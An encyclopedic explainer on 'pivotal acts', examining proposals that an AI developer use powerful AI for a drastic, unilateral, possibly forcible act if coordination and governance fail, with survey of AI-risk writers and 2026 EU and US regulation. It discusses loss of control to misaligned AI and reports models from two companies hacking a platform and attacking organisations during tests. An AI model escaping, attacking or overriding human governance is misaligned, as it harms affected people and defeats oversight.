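# Using powerful AI for a drastic unilateral act only if coordination and governance are judged to have failed

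## What a pivotal act is and why AI is thought to be needed for it

In writing on AI risk, a pivotal act is an action that greatly and lastingly raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, usually by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term in 2015. Some writers hold that a company with powerful enough AI should carry out such an act, but only if agreements and regulation have failed to contain the danger.

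The danger is that developers, the companies or projects building the most capable AI systems, will fail to align them. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, even when it is powerful and unsupervised. A misaligned AI pursues other goals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast AI development should go, treats misalignment as the route to an irreversible loss of human control, since a more capable model is more likely to have goals its developers did not intend and better able to escape its developers' control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers this loss of control alongside two older dangers of arms races, war and being overtaken by a rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that present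 training methods do not produce agents anyone could trust with the power of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky's bar for alignment is far lower than the word suggests. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that anyone who got that far could bring the risk under 5 percent with a little more effort. An AI could meet this bar and still not be reliable in the ordinary sense. When a plan starts from "a developer with an aligned AI", it is worth asking whether its author means a reliable AI or one that only meets Yudkowsky's bar.

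### Why one safe project is not enough

Even if a careful developer builds an aligned AI, other developers may still build an unaligned one. Yudkowsky argues that this problem gets worse with time, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so less and less capable groups become able to build a dangerous system. He guesses that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Building only a harmless system would not help either, he argues, because it would not stop a developer six months behind from building a dangerous one.

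*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries developing AI, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each runs some risk of catastrophe in every month of development. The leader halts its capability research for twelve months and works on safety instead, while the follower continues at full speed. Gan computes the chance of a catastrophe under two assumptions about when the danger ends. Under the first, the danger from both countries ends, "for example through a defensive intervention", as soon as either reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the second, the follower remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

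The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent under the first rule, but only from 99 percent to 94 percent under the second. The leader behaves identically under both, and nearly all the value of its caution depends on the assumption that something then stops the follower from causing a catastrophe. Gan says explicitly that this is an assumption, not a result derived from the model. A pivotal act is, roughly, any action that would make the assumption true.

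The percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They start from another group's judgment that unrestrained development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They also depend on how careful the follower is. The 94 percent figure falls to 62 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. So a leader could remove much of the danger by giving away its safety research, without stopping anybody. On these inputs the remaining risk is still very large, and it is what worries people who talk about pivotal acts.

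### A guarded definition

Yudkowsky's definition appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on alignment theory and other subjects. The article, *Pivotal act*, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls this a guarded term, meaning one that readers should take care not to apply too broadly, and spends more space on preventing such misuse than on the definition.

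The reason is that Yudkowsky expected a certain kind of argument. Someone claims that a project matters enormously, a critic shows that it does not, and the claimant then says that it is still relevant through some longer chain of causes. Grant money makes this argument more tempting. If a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", a researcher may prefer to write about lorry drivers losing their jobs because he knows he can finish that paper. He can then add that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race. Each link may hold, but the effect at the end of the chain is tiny, and almost any research would count as relevant by that standard.

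Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate what counts as pivotal. Most cards are ordinary inventions, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that makes the dealer 1 percent slower is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though that increase would be welcome.

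The article does not say where the boundary between those cases falls, and it concedes that the category would be unnecessary if each project's effect could be reliably quantified. This leaves the term open to an objection from a commenter on a 2022 forum post about its meaning, who said that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of modest protection, and only rarely does a dramatic rescue save one. Another commenter replied that a general rule about complex systems doesn't show when a situation is an exception to it, and that he saw no smooth path to a good outcome without someone deliberately taking a large action. The two disagree less about the term than about whether many small improvements can add up to safety, which would make a pivotal act unnecessary.

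### How the meaning moved

The original Arbital article used "pivotal" for any event that decisively settled the future, good or bad, so an AI wiping out humanity was as pivotal as an act that prevented this. But alignment researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone. Asking how hard a pivotal act is makes little sense if the answer has to cover ways of destroying the world, which may be much easier than saving it. By late 2021 usage had shifted to the good events, and an editor revised the article to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. Arbital now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds.

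In the same period, the term became more widely used. The forum writer Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls first hearing it in 2020, and hearing it much more often after MIRI published a series of conversations on alignment in 2021. He thinks most people picked it up from context without reading the definition, and says some had come to use it for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complains that many people hear the phrase and picture someone deploying an AI to take over the world.

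One of Raemon's commenters qualified his complaint about delay. If a plan will secure a good future provided humanity survives another six years, then a six-year delay combined with that plan is pivotal. A delay that can last as long as alignment research takes also qualifies. A limited delay with no such plan does not meet the definition, and Raemon says people who had proposed one tended to be surprised when he pointed this out.

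Yudkowsky came to use the term more narrowly than his article does. In *AGI Ruin*, a pivotal act is one that prevents other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. Most of the later argument concerns acts of this kind, but the broad definition also covers others, including the best-known example on Arbital.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In this example, a developer has a limited AI whose makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. It can still follow an instruction to find a way to copy human researchers into software and run them fast, with as little error as possible. The result is fifty uploaded researchers who think at 10,000 times normal speed.

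In one hour of outside time, each of them can do nearly fourteen months of thinking, and in four days, more than a century. If the developer is only three months ahead of its nearest rival, that lead amounts to 2,500 years of thinking.

None of this solves alignment, which the researchers still have to do, and as Arbital says, they might fail. The act counts as pivotal because it changes what success depends on. Without it, the same fifty people are in a race, working at the same speed as everybody else, with no time to check their results. Afterwards they have practically unlimited time, most of the remaining danger is gone, and the best strategy for everyone who cares about the outcome has changed.

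The second reason does more to separate this case from merely useful ones. Without the AI there would be no uploads, so this single act accounts for the whole difference between rushed research and centuries of unhurried research, rather than adding one more contribution to a large pool.

Arbital does not count as pivotal the building of an AI locked up so tightly that it can output only proofs of theorems its operators have chosen in advance, which a simple program then checks. Such an AI might be quite safe, and it would greatly help mathematics, which is useful in alignment research. But many other things also contribute to mathematical progress, no one knows of a particular theorem whose proof would make the world safe, and switching on the AI would not immediately change the race between developers. Arbital excludes a cure for cancer as well. If someone found a decisive use for the theorem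 prover, MIRI would move it to the top of its list.

The upload example also has a weakness, because it assumes that alignment research is limited by how fast researchers can think. If the researchers also need to train AI systems and look at the results, then at 10,000 times normal speed they would wait nearly four centuries of their own time for a two-week experiment on ordinary hardware. They could do a lot of theory in the meantime, but their research as a whole would speed up by less than a factor of 10,000.

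### Where AI comes into it

The definition does not mention AI as the means. Arbital's list of candidates includes raising human intelligence well beyond its present maximum, by any method. The claim that a pivotal act needs AI is separate, and the clearest short argument for it comes from a September 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment.

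There Yudkowsky describes what he regards as the good case. For somewhere between three months and two years, only a very few groups have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what capable humans do with their minds, and they are sensible enough not to push it to a lethal level. After that, too many others have it, so somebody must use that period to stop the later groups from destroying the world. He argues that if humans could do this without AI, they could do it today, and he knows of no act that would work. He concludes that the first groups to build AGI must use it for this purpose.

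The weak step in the argument is the claim that humans could not carry out a pivotal act without AI. Yudkowsky knows of no such act within human power, which is evidence for the claim, but only as good as the search behind it. "Could" is also ambiguous, because governments are physically able to halt AI development, but he doubts that they will. The argument for using AI therefore rests partly on a political forecast, and a reader who is more hopeful about governments has less reason to accept it. Yudkowsky also denies that any weak, safely limited AI would be enough, which makes such a plan much harder to time.

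Ngo proposed using the AI instead to make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that this would take an AI that writes AI code and understands human psychology in great detail, and he considers those abilities more dangerous than the ones other pivotal acts require. If so, a developer ought to carry out the less demanding act first. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his wider view depended on it, and the two did not settle it. He suggested that systems trained to understand things, but not to pursue goals in the world, might be safer than Yudkowsky allows.

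### Pivotal, unilateral, forcible

Yudkowsky usually illustrates the power a pivotal act would need with an example so drastic that he can truthfully say he does not advocate it. Perhaps inevitably, readers concluded that a pivotal act is by nature something one group does to everybody else. This view conflates three properties that can easily occur separately.

An act is pivotal if its effect is large and lasting, unilateral if one party decides on it without the agreement of the others it affects, and forcible if it stops people who object. The fifty uploads would be pivotal, and unilateral if the developer told nobody, but not forcible, because rival projects could carry on as before, though they would matter less. A developer that quietly pauses its own work acts unilaterally, but the pause is neither pivotal nor forcible. If the developer used its AI to shut down every rival project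 against the owners' will, and the shutdown lasted, the act would be pivotal, unilateral and forcible.

Some participants therefore hold that an effective moratorium backed by governments would itself be a pivotal act. Governments would use force against anyone who broke it, but the act would not be unilateral. These participants worry about how long a moratorium would last with the means of enforcement governments now have, and they think AI could help make it more durable. Others reply that governments would never agree to use enforcement tools powerful enough to matter, so in practice the act would take nearly everyone by surprise and destroy trust, no matter who was officially responsible for it. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

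Raemon's point about delay also applies to agreements. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Whether the plan would be pivotal depends on the pause's lasting effects. In Gan's model, a two-year pause that both countries respect lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to finish afterwards ends the danger from both, but only to 79 percent if the other remains dangerous until it finishes too.

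If a moratorium can be pivotal, then coordination and governance might bring about the same pivotal result as a developer's unilateral act. Coordination means agreement among developers or states to limit dangerous AI development, and governance means the laws, regulators and treaties that could enforce the limits. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, uses "pivotal process" when many institutions each do a part and keeps "pivotal act" for a single large act. The view that a developer should act only after coordination and governance have failed is therefore about when one party may impose a pivotal result on the rest without their agreement.

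## The conditional proposal and who has put it forward

The conditional proposal says that a developer should carry out a pivotal act only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Coordination and governance have failed, in the judgment of whoever has to decide. This judgment is the trigger.
2. The developer's AI can carry out the act.
3. The AI is aligned enough for the developer to trust it with the act.
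4. Nothing less drastic would do.

Different writers state these conditions separately or take them for granted, and no well-known text seems to contain all four. "Only if" makes each condition necessary, so a developer that acts while one of them is false breaks the rule, but the rule does not require a developer to act once all four are true. Some writers think the developer would then have a duty to act, while others say only that acting might be right.

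The proposal requires both that coordination is judged to have failed and that nothing less drastic would work. The second condition implies the first, because an agreement is less drastic than a developer forcibly stopping its rivals. But judging agreements separately makes it harder for a developer to pass over a slow one because acting alone would be quicker. The second condition still matters after agreements have collapsed, because a leading developer could still share its safety research, as in Gan's model.

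The conditions also affect each other, because the more an AI has to be able to do, the harder it is to trust. One sceptic in a 2022 discussion argued that if a developer stopped its rivals by force, every government would treat it as an enemy. The developer would have to hold out against them all, and then either take over from them or win them round to stop them from starting again. The sceptic doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. Someone replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments. That is plausible for Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers, but hardly for an act that shuts down other people's companies.

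How much alignment is enough depends on what the developer expects to happen if it doesn't act. A developer who is sure that a rival will destroy the world within months could reasonably risk using a rather unreliable AI, which is how Yudkowsky arrives at his very low standard for alignment. So the more pessimistic a developer is about coordination, the less alignment it will require, and if it misjudges coordination, it will also misjudge how much alignment it needs.

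### Planning the act from the start, and ruling it out

Some people think a developer should aim for a unilateral act from the beginning. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this makes a successful pivotal act multiple orders of magnitude more likely than aiming for one that many governments carry out together, even after allowing for the hostile reactions such a plan would provoke. He gave no calculation. If he is right, waiting for talks to fail before pursuing a unilateral act would mostly waste time.

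Critch opposes even forming the intention to act unilaterally, partly because it would frighten other developers and governments. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he acknowledges that involving many people and institutions takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical in the end and require less extreme risks.

A person can be pessimistic about governments and still rule out a unilateral act. A participant in the discussion of Critch's argument described a coherent view on which regulating AI is hard but necessary, because a unilateral act would be bad. Someone with this view would respond to a failed treaty by trying for another one, whereas under the conditional proposal the failure would remove one of the developer's reasons not to act unilaterally.

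In practice, the conditional proposal is closer to Wentworth's position than it sounds. A developer can act after coordination fails only if it has the AI by then, so it has to work towards that AI during negotiations. The main difference is that a successful agreement would stop the developer from acting.

### Failure as a premise

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, defended the idea of such an act by a developer against the objection that a small part of humanity should not have so much control over the future. He agreed that, ideally, a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would steer the transition to AGI. Since there isn't one, he wrote, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

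Soares treats coordination as having already failed in 2022, so nobody has to establish the failure later. He describes no negotiation that must first break down and offers no test that a developer could apply in, say, 2028. He also expects little from design by committee, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today. An international body could therefore be created and still fall short of the competent collaboration he has in mind, so it is hard to say what would make his premise false.

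Soares is much stricter about what should happen after the act. He thinks the group that acts should end the immediate danger and then leave the long-term future to some process that allows for moral growth. It should not lock in its own values, or those of its country or even of present-day humanity. He compares doing so to the Romans fixing their morals for ever. None of the four conditions contains this restriction, so a developer could meet them all, carry out the act and keep the power it had gained, which Soares would consider a tragedy.

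Soares gives several reasons to think the group would hand over power. He argues that anyone who solves alignment well enough to end the danger has shown great competence and uncommon sanity, and that the serious alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. But alignment researchers might not be in charge. A leading company also has executives and investors, and a government might take an interest by then.

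Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, came closer to a conditional rule in a reply to Critch the same year. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act isn't necessarily a good idea. But a few developers may find themselves able to carry one out anyway, and in that unusual situation, he wrote, "maybe you should take a pivotal act". He suggested spreading a norm that good people who "stumble into" an AI capable of such an act should use it.

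Alexander's norm does not require anyone to try an agreement first. He infers that governance has failed, taking the fact that a developer has such an AI as evidence that existing regulation was insufficient. On alignment, he would have the developer weigh the risk that its own AI is misaligned if it acts now against the risk that somebody else builds a misaligned one if it waits. He asks whether there is any reason to expect developers to be systematically biased in this comparison, and leaves the question open.

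Alexander did not think the norm would speed up a race. He argued that bad people who want to seize power can do so regardless of the norm, so it affects only people who care about humanity's future, and they should be equally happy whichever of them wins. This argument works only if good developers recognise one another as good. Alexander said a developer should race against a bad rival, and companies readily think badly of their competitors. He admitted that "good" and "bad" are very simplistic terms, but thought more moral complexity would not change the calculation much.

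### Whether the first developers would act

Soares and Alexander discuss what a developer should do. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd mainly tries to predict what developers would do. He changed his mind within days.

Herd supposes that researchers solve alignment only in the limited sense that an AI follows the orders of the people who control it. If capabilities grow fairly slowly, the first AGI will not be overwhelmingly powerful. An attempted pivotal act could then fail or escalate into a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but the danger of escalation would be greater. Herd first concluded that the first AGI probably wouldn't perform a pivotal act.

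He thought the result would be disastrous. More and more groups would control AIs capable of improving themselves, and whoever attacked first would probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. The parties play only once, so they can't punish an attacker or build trust in later rounds.

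Two days after posting, Herd added that this danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if doing so was risky. In this forecast, the groups act because they are afraid to wait, without first having to conclude that an agreement is out of reach. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't support the idea that developers would treat failed coordination as a condition for acting.

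Herd hopes for an agreement at the last moment. The first people to talk to a superhuman AI might see the danger, declare a global moratorium on AGI development and promise to share the benefits widely so that other governments would join. They would use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. If this could happen, a developer that gave up on coordination shortly before such an AI existed would have done so too early.

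In the comments, Herd also worried that the worst people would move first, because ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction and selfish people may hesitate much less. This is an argument for Alexander's norm, which would encourage scrupulous people to act. It is also a problem for the conditional proposal, because only a scrupulous developer would observe the four conditions, and each one gives that developer another reason to wait.

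### Advice to the leading companies

In 2022 OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, which Yudkowsky and Soares summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. They disagreed with the plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it. Their colleague Rob Bensinger then wrote up a challenge on their behalf, asking Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too. Yudkowsky got the impression that neither company had a plan. One reader would have been very surprised if either had done so little strategic thinking, and found it more believable that they lacked a shared view or a clear document.

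The challenge asked companies for a plan, if necessary with branches for uncertainties they expected to resolve later, and allowed them to blur sensitive details. It did not tell anyone to carry out a pivotal act. The conditional proposal would fit this format well, with one branch in case agreements hold and another in case they fail. Bensinger argued that writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can notice inconsistencies. A developer that published the conditional proposal in this form would have to write down what it counted as failure.

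In the discussion that followed, one participant advised the groups then pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to aim for a pivotal act, and to pick whichever sufficient act required the least alignment. Another replied that thinking humanity needs to aim for a pivotal act is very different from recommending one to those particular groups. This person argued that pivotal acts take a great deal of good judgment, and that capabilities researchers had generally shown bad judgment by doing that research.

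One can reject that opinion of capabilities researchers and still accept the distinction. Even if humanity needs somebody to carry out a pivotal act, any given company may not be fit to do it. Advice to the leading groups reaches all of them, including any that wrongly believe their AI is aligned. Soares could answer that a group that had really solved alignment would be unusually competent and sane, but this applies only to the groups that succeed, and an adviser has to speak before anyone knows which those will be. Being good at aligning an AI also doesn't make a group good at judging whether a treaty can still work.

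More basically, Yudkowsky has admitted that he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out such an act "in anything like the current world", even if the alignment problem were solved. The person he was talking to had not realised that the plan had such a large political component, and worried that a miracle might solve alignment and the world might still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics.

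Someone else in the exchange found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The objection was that a small state would offer little protection. Larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and the team, and after the act Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed other people's valuable property without their consent. So a developer could have an AI capable of the act and still be stopped before using it. The second condition therefore means little unless it covers the developer's political position as well as its AI's abilities.

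### When a state seeks the advantage

In December 2024, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI governance think tank, compared three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who spread defensive AI through society before dangerous AI becomes common. Under strategic advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies and tries to be first to build powerful, aligned AI. A global moratorium would slow or halt frontier development.

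| Strategy | Circumstances that favour it | Possible changes of course |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Easier alignment and more time | To either of the others |
| Strategic advantage | Little time, with easy or moderately difficult alignment, especially if cooperation looks unlikely | Very hard to leave |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment, or extremely little time | Perhaps to cooperative development |

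The researchers find strategic advantage more viable when international cooperation looks unlikely, which is the closest they come to the conditional proposal. They also think it is the riskiest of the three strategies. They ranked the strategies by judgment rather than calculation, and they assumed a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between them, which they call unrealistic. Someone who already expects a race to end in war should rate strategic advantage lower.

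Failed cooperation is not always a reason to pursue strategic advantage, either. If alignment is very hard, the researchers say, it makes no difference who wins, because nobody can control the result. They would then prefer a moratorium, although they consider it the least feasible of the three options. A developer in that situation would also fail the conditional proposal's alignment condition, however badly the negotiations had gone.

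Under this strategy, a government or an alliance would decide, rather than a lone developer, and the researchers want it to answer to elected bodies and civilian overseers. It would have to commit itself years in advance because building up a lead takes that long, whereas a developer could in principle wait until it had a suitable AI before deciding. The strategy aims for lasting dominance, which a state might or might not use for a pivotal act.

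The comparison recommends cooperative development as the default, assuming it can work, partly because it is the easiest option for a country to abandon if circumstances change. The conditional proposal has a similar structure, with the more dangerous option held in reserve. But that option is hard to postpone because it requires an early commitment. A country that waits for proof that cooperation has failed may have lost its lead by then, while starting to race early makes cooperation less likely to succeed.

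### Plans from 2025 and 2026

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) arranges his options by how much political will they need. With strong international cooperation, he envisions ten years of slow, controlled development and heavy investment in safety. With only the US government's support, there might be one to three years of lead time to spend on safety. If a leading company has to act alone, it uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands over to its AIs quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way. In an even worse case, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

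In Greenblatt's scheme, the developer attempts less as political support declines. The conditional proposal reverses this by reserving the developer's most ambitious action for when governments have done little. But the political conditions that make a drastic act seem necessary may also leave the developer with little time and few resources to prepare it safely.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, covers four possible futures, and *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls it the broadest plan yet published. The four are a coordinated global halt, a national project that gives the United States dominance, private development under light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to interfere with each other's dangerous AI projects. Barnett and Scher favour the halt.

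Barnett and Scher also wrote, with two colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Soares saw a similar lack of political will in 2022 and concluded that the task fell to a developer. Barnett, Scher and their colleagues drafted an agreement anyway and hope it will guide research and policy.

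The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out the proposed US–Chinese delay in full and calls it the least bad plan its authors know of. According to a summary by Timewell, a Japanese company, it also sketches four alternatives: sabotaging China, spending some of the American lead on safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely. Sabotage is the most obviously forcible of these, but it would target only one country, so it would not by itself stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

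Alexander contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, and in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he calls the plan "our best hope to do something actually good". He cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, when whoever has a plausible plan ready can shape what follows. This is compatible with his 2022 comment, since a person can campaign for an agreement and still think a developer should act if there is none. But the plan he now wants ready for a crisis is an agreement between governments. MIRI has also moved toward supporting such an agreement, and by 2024 the Convergence researchers listed it among the supporters of a global moratorium.

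No prominent writer appears to have stated an explicit rule in 2025 or 2026 that a developer should carry out a pivotal act only if governance fails. No leading developer appears to have said publicly whether it would follow such a rule. The Convergence researchers mention a contrary approach, a "checklist" from Anthropic. As they describe it, the developer first verifies that its AI is aligned, then hands the technology to the government or some other more accountable decision-maker for defensive purposes. The companies' silence is weak evidence about their intentions, since a company that planned to stop its rivals would have good reason not to announce it.

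## What it means for coordination and governance to have failed

A developer that adopted the conditional proposal would at some point have to decide that coordination and governance had failed. That can mean at least four things:

- Absence: no binding agreement limits dangerous AI development.
- Inadequacy: rules exist, but they would not stop a dangerous project.
- Breach: somebody has broken an agreement.
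- Poor prospects: adequate coordination has become too unlikely in the time left.

Coordination and governance can fail by being absent, as when Nate Soares wrote in 2022 that no competent worldwide collaboration existed, or by being inadequate, as when Alexander inferred that existing regulation had been insufficient. Neither kind of failure settles what a developer should do, because that depends on what coordination can still achieve. Only a judgment that its prospects are poor bears directly on that question.

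Coordination has not necessarily failed just because no treaty exists yet. If governments were going to sign a good treaty on 1 April, a developer that acted in March because there was none would have stopped its rivals by force to save a month. A treaty can also be in force while its members prepare to leave it. Legislators can strengthen weak rules, and a breach can be repaired or go unnoticed. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a radar station it had built near Krasnoyarsk that decade violated its treaty with the United States on missile defences. It dismantled the station, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that banned such weapons.

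So absence, inadequacy and breach are at best evidence about the prospects for coordination, which the developer has to forecast. Anyone can look up whether a treaty exists. Judging whether a law is adequate is harder, because the project it would have to restrain may not exist yet, but lawyers can at least read the law. Nobody can observe that adequate coordination has become too unlikely. If the developer acts, the talks end, and nobody learns whether they would have succeeded. If it waits and gets a treaty that it had given a 5 percent chance, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The developer would also make this forecast only once, so it could not check its percentages against thousands of outcomes, as weather forecasters can.

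A partial remedy is to test forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a particular bill will pass within a year. Forecasters with a good record on those would deserve more trust on the big question, but it is hard to say how much more, because a treaty between rival powers on superintelligence has no close precedent.

### European law

If failure means that governance is absent, it has not failed in Europe, because the European Union's AI Act contains binding rules for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

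Inadequacy is harder to assess, but events have provided a test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings for that month or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. By then the Commission had penalised nobody in the nearly five months since the first disclosure,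 while the follower in Gan's model is only six months behind the leader.

The companies may also dispute that the law applies. The Act exempts some research activities, and several lawyers think the exemption covers models in testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The Commission takes a position between these two. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That rule is sensible for escapes that people survive, but it makes the law apply too late for an AI whose first escape is the catastrophe.

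The Act is vague about prevention too. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in the spring of 2026, points out that companies must reduce serious risks, but neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies by how much or how to measure the reduction. Each company therefore largely decides for itself what risk is acceptable. A company that expected to build superintelligence within a year might not care much about a fine or losing European customers.

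The European Commission maintains that its AI rules suffice. But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the journalist Joana Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that current safeguards against AI threats were entirely inadequate. The Commission and Hobbs may have different threats in mind. A regulator can have adequate powers over products sold in Europe and still be unable to stop a dangerous project in California or Beijing.

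The best-known setback in European AI law came in July 2026, when an amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that this category covers AI in recruitment, credit scoring, medical devices and similar uses, and that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Someone worried about unfair hiring software has good reason to call the delay a failure, but a developer deciding whether to stop a catastrophic AI could treat it only as a sign that European legislators are willing to postpone burdensome rules.

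### American law

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a wide release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. Just Security argues that no regulator could have demanded this or stopped a broad release. At the time, only California and New York had laws imposing enforceable duties on developers of the most capable models, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Both laws require companies to disclose information about their models, but neither lets a regulator halt deployment, so these binding rules would not stop a dangerous project.

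Just Security proposes giving regulators the power to pause a model's deployment when its capabilities cross a line set in advance. This would be a substantial improvement, but regulators could intervene only when a developer wanted to make the model broadly available, not during training or testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out their attacks during tests. Even if Congress enacted the whole proposal, a developer who feared a catastrophe before release would still consider American governance inadequate.

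The prospects for state AI regulation changed a good deal during 2026. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state senate, but its Republican author then unseated a state senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026) and plans to bring the legislation back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a version that a privacy group said removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

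In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the largest models. The original would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also plans to require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. A group of business leaders has gone further and asked for the government to have authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

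None of this is law, and the new majorities are short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trahan's additions cover only reporting and auditing, so even if they pass, American law might still be inadequate to stop a project. But a forecaster who saw little chance of American legislation in February would have had to revise that estimate by December, although the law had hardly changed.

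### International limits

No international agreement limits how capable an AI anyone may build. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. So whether agreement is "absent" depends on what the agreement is supposed to limit.

States have not agreed on a binding limit even for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject than superintelligence. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of a UN weapons convention agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The willing countries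 could negotiate elsewhere, but a limit on advanced AI that left out the United States would not bind most of the leading developers.

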